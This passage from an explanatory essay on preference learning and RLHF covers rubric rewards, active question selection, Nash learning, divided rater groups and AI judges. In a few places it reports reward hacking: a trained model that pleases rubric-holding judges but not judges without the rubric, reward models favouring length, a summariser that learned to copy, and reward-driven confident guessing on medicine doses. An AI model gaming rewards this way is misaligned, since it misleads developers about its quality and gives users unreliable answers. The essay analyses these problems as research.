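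Keeney was right that nominal weights can mislead, but equalising the ranges does not always fix the problem. Nair knew what retained earnings of 8 per cent meant, whereas the range of a judge's scores also depends on how well the judge can recognise the criterion. Fan and colleagues defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria each answer met, so their experiment tests whether the sum counts criteria properly, not whether anyone values them equally.

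Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replaced the sum with a model from psychological testing. In its standard form, an answer of quality q meets a criterion with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(q − d))

where d is the criterion's difficulty and a measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. With a = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the answer and the criterion as opponents. A neural network predicts a and d from the text of the question and the criterion. Across four datasets, the method scored 1.7 points above a standard baseline. When the program checked only the most informative half of the criteria, its score stayed within 0.1 points of the baseline with full checking.

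Methods that add up criteria can't include one that nobody wrote down. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test with three strong judges from different model families. Judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric, but the model from before training when they didn't. Using a stronger judge during training reduced false credit for meeting criteria but didn't solve this problem. The prenatal testing program had the same limitation.

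### Choosing questions again

Ibarz's team had stopped using disagreement among reward predictors to choose clips, but Asghari and colleagues revived the idea for language models. For each request, their program samples several answers from the current language model and uses an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which two to compare. It updates the language model and the reward model after every batch of 64 requests.

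A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way with fewer than 20,000 choices matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The ordinary version collected all its comparisons from the original model's answers before training, so the tenfold reduction in choices comes from updating during training as well as from choosing questions. It also comes from a small change that stopped performance from collapsing. The researchers extrapolate that the reduction would be a thousandfold with a million choices.

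A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated all the choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, and the same simulator was used to evaluate the results. The saving could be smaller with human raters, who get tired and change their standards, and whose preferences may not fit the formula.

Others have taken up the older statistical theory of choosing informative questions. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, make the calculation feasible by estimating uncertainty only in the reward model's final layer, about 512 numbers. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose batches of trajectory pairs by optimal experimental design, much as conjoint analysts choose product cards. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*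 (2026) uses a related design to prove a bound on how many labels a learner needs. The last two papers mainly contribute theory.

These methods choose questions for raters so that one model can serve everybody, whereas the prenatal testing program questioned the person it was about to advise. A chatbot can also question its user, in ordinary language and without a fixed list of attributes. If someone asks for an explanation of inflation, it can ask whether the explanation is for a child or for an economics exam. It is harder to decide when another question is worth the user's time. Comparisons of single replies may not help with this, because raters judge a question against a finished answer without seeing the better answer the question might have led to.

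### Circular preferences and divided groups

A single score for each answer can't represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) therefore train a preference model that takes two answers together and predicts which one a random person would prefer. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, like the random mixture in duelling bandits. They drew on earlier work, citing the preference-based methods of 2011 and the survey of 2017. Kaufmann and colleagues credit another group with first proposing the approach for reinforcement learning from human feedback, also in 2023.

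Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups of people, each of which has a preference about only one pair of answers. Let the groups make up 30, 35 and 35 per cent of the population. The first prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. People without a preference choose at random, so the votes are:

| Comparison | Winner | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | 65% |
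| A and C | A | 67.5% |
| B and C | C | 67.5% |

A Bradley–Terry model scores A slightly higher than B or C, so a policy that only maximises this score always answers A, even though B would win 65 per cent of the votes against A. The Nash policy answers A 35 per cent of the time, B 35 per cent and C 30 per cent. A small change in the groups' sizes changes the Nash policy only slightly, but it can make the score-maximising policy switch completely from one answer to another.

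Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. PaLM 2 preferred the best of twelve Nash variants to ordinary RLHF 59.8 per cent of the time. Several other variants lost to RLHF, and simple self-play won 48.9 per cent of the time. Picking the best of twelve exaggerates the advantage, and the researchers say they didn't aim to show that either approach was superior. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extended the Nash method to image generators.

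A random mixture of answers still gives many people one they like less. If preferences form a cycle because groups differ, it would be better to identify each user's group. Cobot had a separate policy for each user, and marketing researchers had estimated individual part-worths, the value each person places on each product feature, since the 1990s. RLHF largely returned to a single reward function for everyone.

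In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) examine what a reward model learns from people whose preferences differ. In their simulated control tasks, everyone wants to avoid unsafe states, but people disagree about things such as speed. When the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others, the reward model correctly preferred safe behaviour but also overrated the majority's favourite speed. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies more than a certain share of the data, its preferences determine the model's entire ranking.

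Their alternative uses a hidden variable to learn several kinds of behaviour from the crowd, then trains a higher-level policy to combine them for a new task. This was much safer than training on the new task's reward alone. They contrast it with earlier work by Poddar and colleagues, who used a similar model to identify individual users' preferences. The prenatal researchers' mixture of patient types had much the same purpose. The newer models can handle richer behaviour, but they still need enough answers from a person, or from similar people, to infer what that person wants.

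When everyone must share one model, someone has to choose a rule for combining their preferences. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* treats this as a problem of social choice, the theory behind voting rules. It proves that the Bradley–Terry model and many generalisations of it fail basic requirements from that theory, and develops rules that satisfy them.

### How much of the judging do people still do?

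Many of these experiments used a language model as the judge. Anthropic had already used one to generate comparisons about harmlessness, as Rafailov and colleagues note, and humans guided it mainly through written principles. *Focal Reward* (2026) says that training for open-ended tasks now often uses AI judges with rubrics.

AI judges are cheap, but the wording of the question affects their answers, as it does for people. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which summary covered the important points better, it chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 47 per cent of the time. When they also asked about conciseness, it chose DPO's 54 per cent of the time, closer to the 58 per cent for human judges. Without the mention of conciseness, GPT-4 tended to choose longer, more repetitive summaries.

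For some tasks, a program can evaluate a model's output in place of a person or an AI judge. It can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run tests on computer code, and return 1 for success and 0 for failure. Gunjal and colleagues describe this as a rubric with a single criterion. Such checks can also produce comparisons. In Lambert's example, a model is asked to describe the ocean with and without an instruction to write in lowercase. Code can then check which description follows the instruction and mark it as the better one.

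Checks work only where a correct result exists, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) emphasises. They also don't assess the reasoning that led to the result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites research in which combining checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

Human comparisons remain common where no answer is simply correct, such as choosing between two poems. According to Lambert, almost everyone who trains on preferences still reduces them to pairs with a chosen and a rejected answer. He says a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, and much of the first batches is thrown away. Human comparisons have also become valuable for evaluation. Lambert reports that Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting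 to sell comparison tests to companies.

None of this gives a reliable figure for the share of training that rests on human comparisons. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of post-training, and very few developers release both their human data and their methods. The share also depends on what counts as a human comparison. In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, for example, a model made all the choices, but it had learned from people.

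Human work has partly moved from comparing answers to supplying the standards for judging them. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a language model could replace people in writing rubrics, but it did better when it had trusted reference answers to work from. Training with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers gave a HealthBench score of 35.9 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for rubrics written by people and 32.0 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers.

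### What large datasets can and can't replace

Standard gambles disappeared from the main line of development, although training still involves risk. Suppose a chatbot isn't sure of the safe dose of a medicine. A correct answer has a reward of 2, admitting that it doesn't know has 0, and a wrong dose has −4. A model that maximises its average reward should guess whenever the chance of being wrong is below one third, since at that point

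(2/3) × 2 + (1/3) × (−4) = 0

Nobody asked the raters whether they would accept a one-in-three chance of a wrong dose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the −4 means only that 98 per cent of them would choose the admission over the wrong dose. The same share might reject a misspelt name. More comparisons would estimate that share more precisely, but wouldn't show how much risk people would accept.

There are good reasons to leave gambles out. Gambles are slow, people distort probabilities, and the stakes of most chatbot answers are low. Developers can also handle serious risks separately, through rules or safety training. But the number of comparisons can't substitute for gambles, because it measures something else. Leaving gambles out may contribute to chatbots' tendency to guess confidently, although raters who fail to notice errors would have the same effect.

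Training a neural network on many examples is a better replacement for Keeney's independence tests. The network takes the whole answer as input and can learn that a detail matters in one context but not in another, so nobody has to assume that an answer's value is the sum of the values of its parts. But it can learn only the interactions that appear in its data.

Rubrics that add up points for separate criteria bring back the assumption that the value of each part is independent of the others. An answer that recommends the wrong medicine can still earn points for stating the dose clearly, although the dose has value only if the medicine is right. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of dependencies between criteria to adjust the judge's scores before adding them up. Keeney would have looked for such dependencies in his interviews with Nair. Researchers who use sums now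 have the same reason to test whether the parts are independent.

Developers also rarely ask the people whose preferences the fitted function is supposed to describe whether it is right. They have practical reasons, since nobody can read a network with billions of parameters, and a function fitted to many people's preferences may not describe any one of them. New comparisons of the trained model's answers test what users will see, and these were enough for Stiennon's team to discover overoptimisation.

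But such tests find faults only after training and don't show what the raters meant. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. A rater who chose several long answers may have liked their content, and a developer could find out by asking whether extra length alone would have made an answer better. In 2019, similar questions might have revealed that labellers and researchers disagreed about copied sentences, before the summariser had learned to copy. Closer contact with labellers in 2020 did improve agreement, but the team changed so much else at the same time that we can't tell how much this improved the summaries.

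Asking people again can influence their answers. The students Lichtenstein and Slovic studied changed their answers under pressure, and a developer who explains what the reward model has learned could persuade raters to accept it. One safeguard would be to show raters pairs of answers that isolate a suspected fault, such as two with the same content but different lengths, without saying which one the reward model scores higher.
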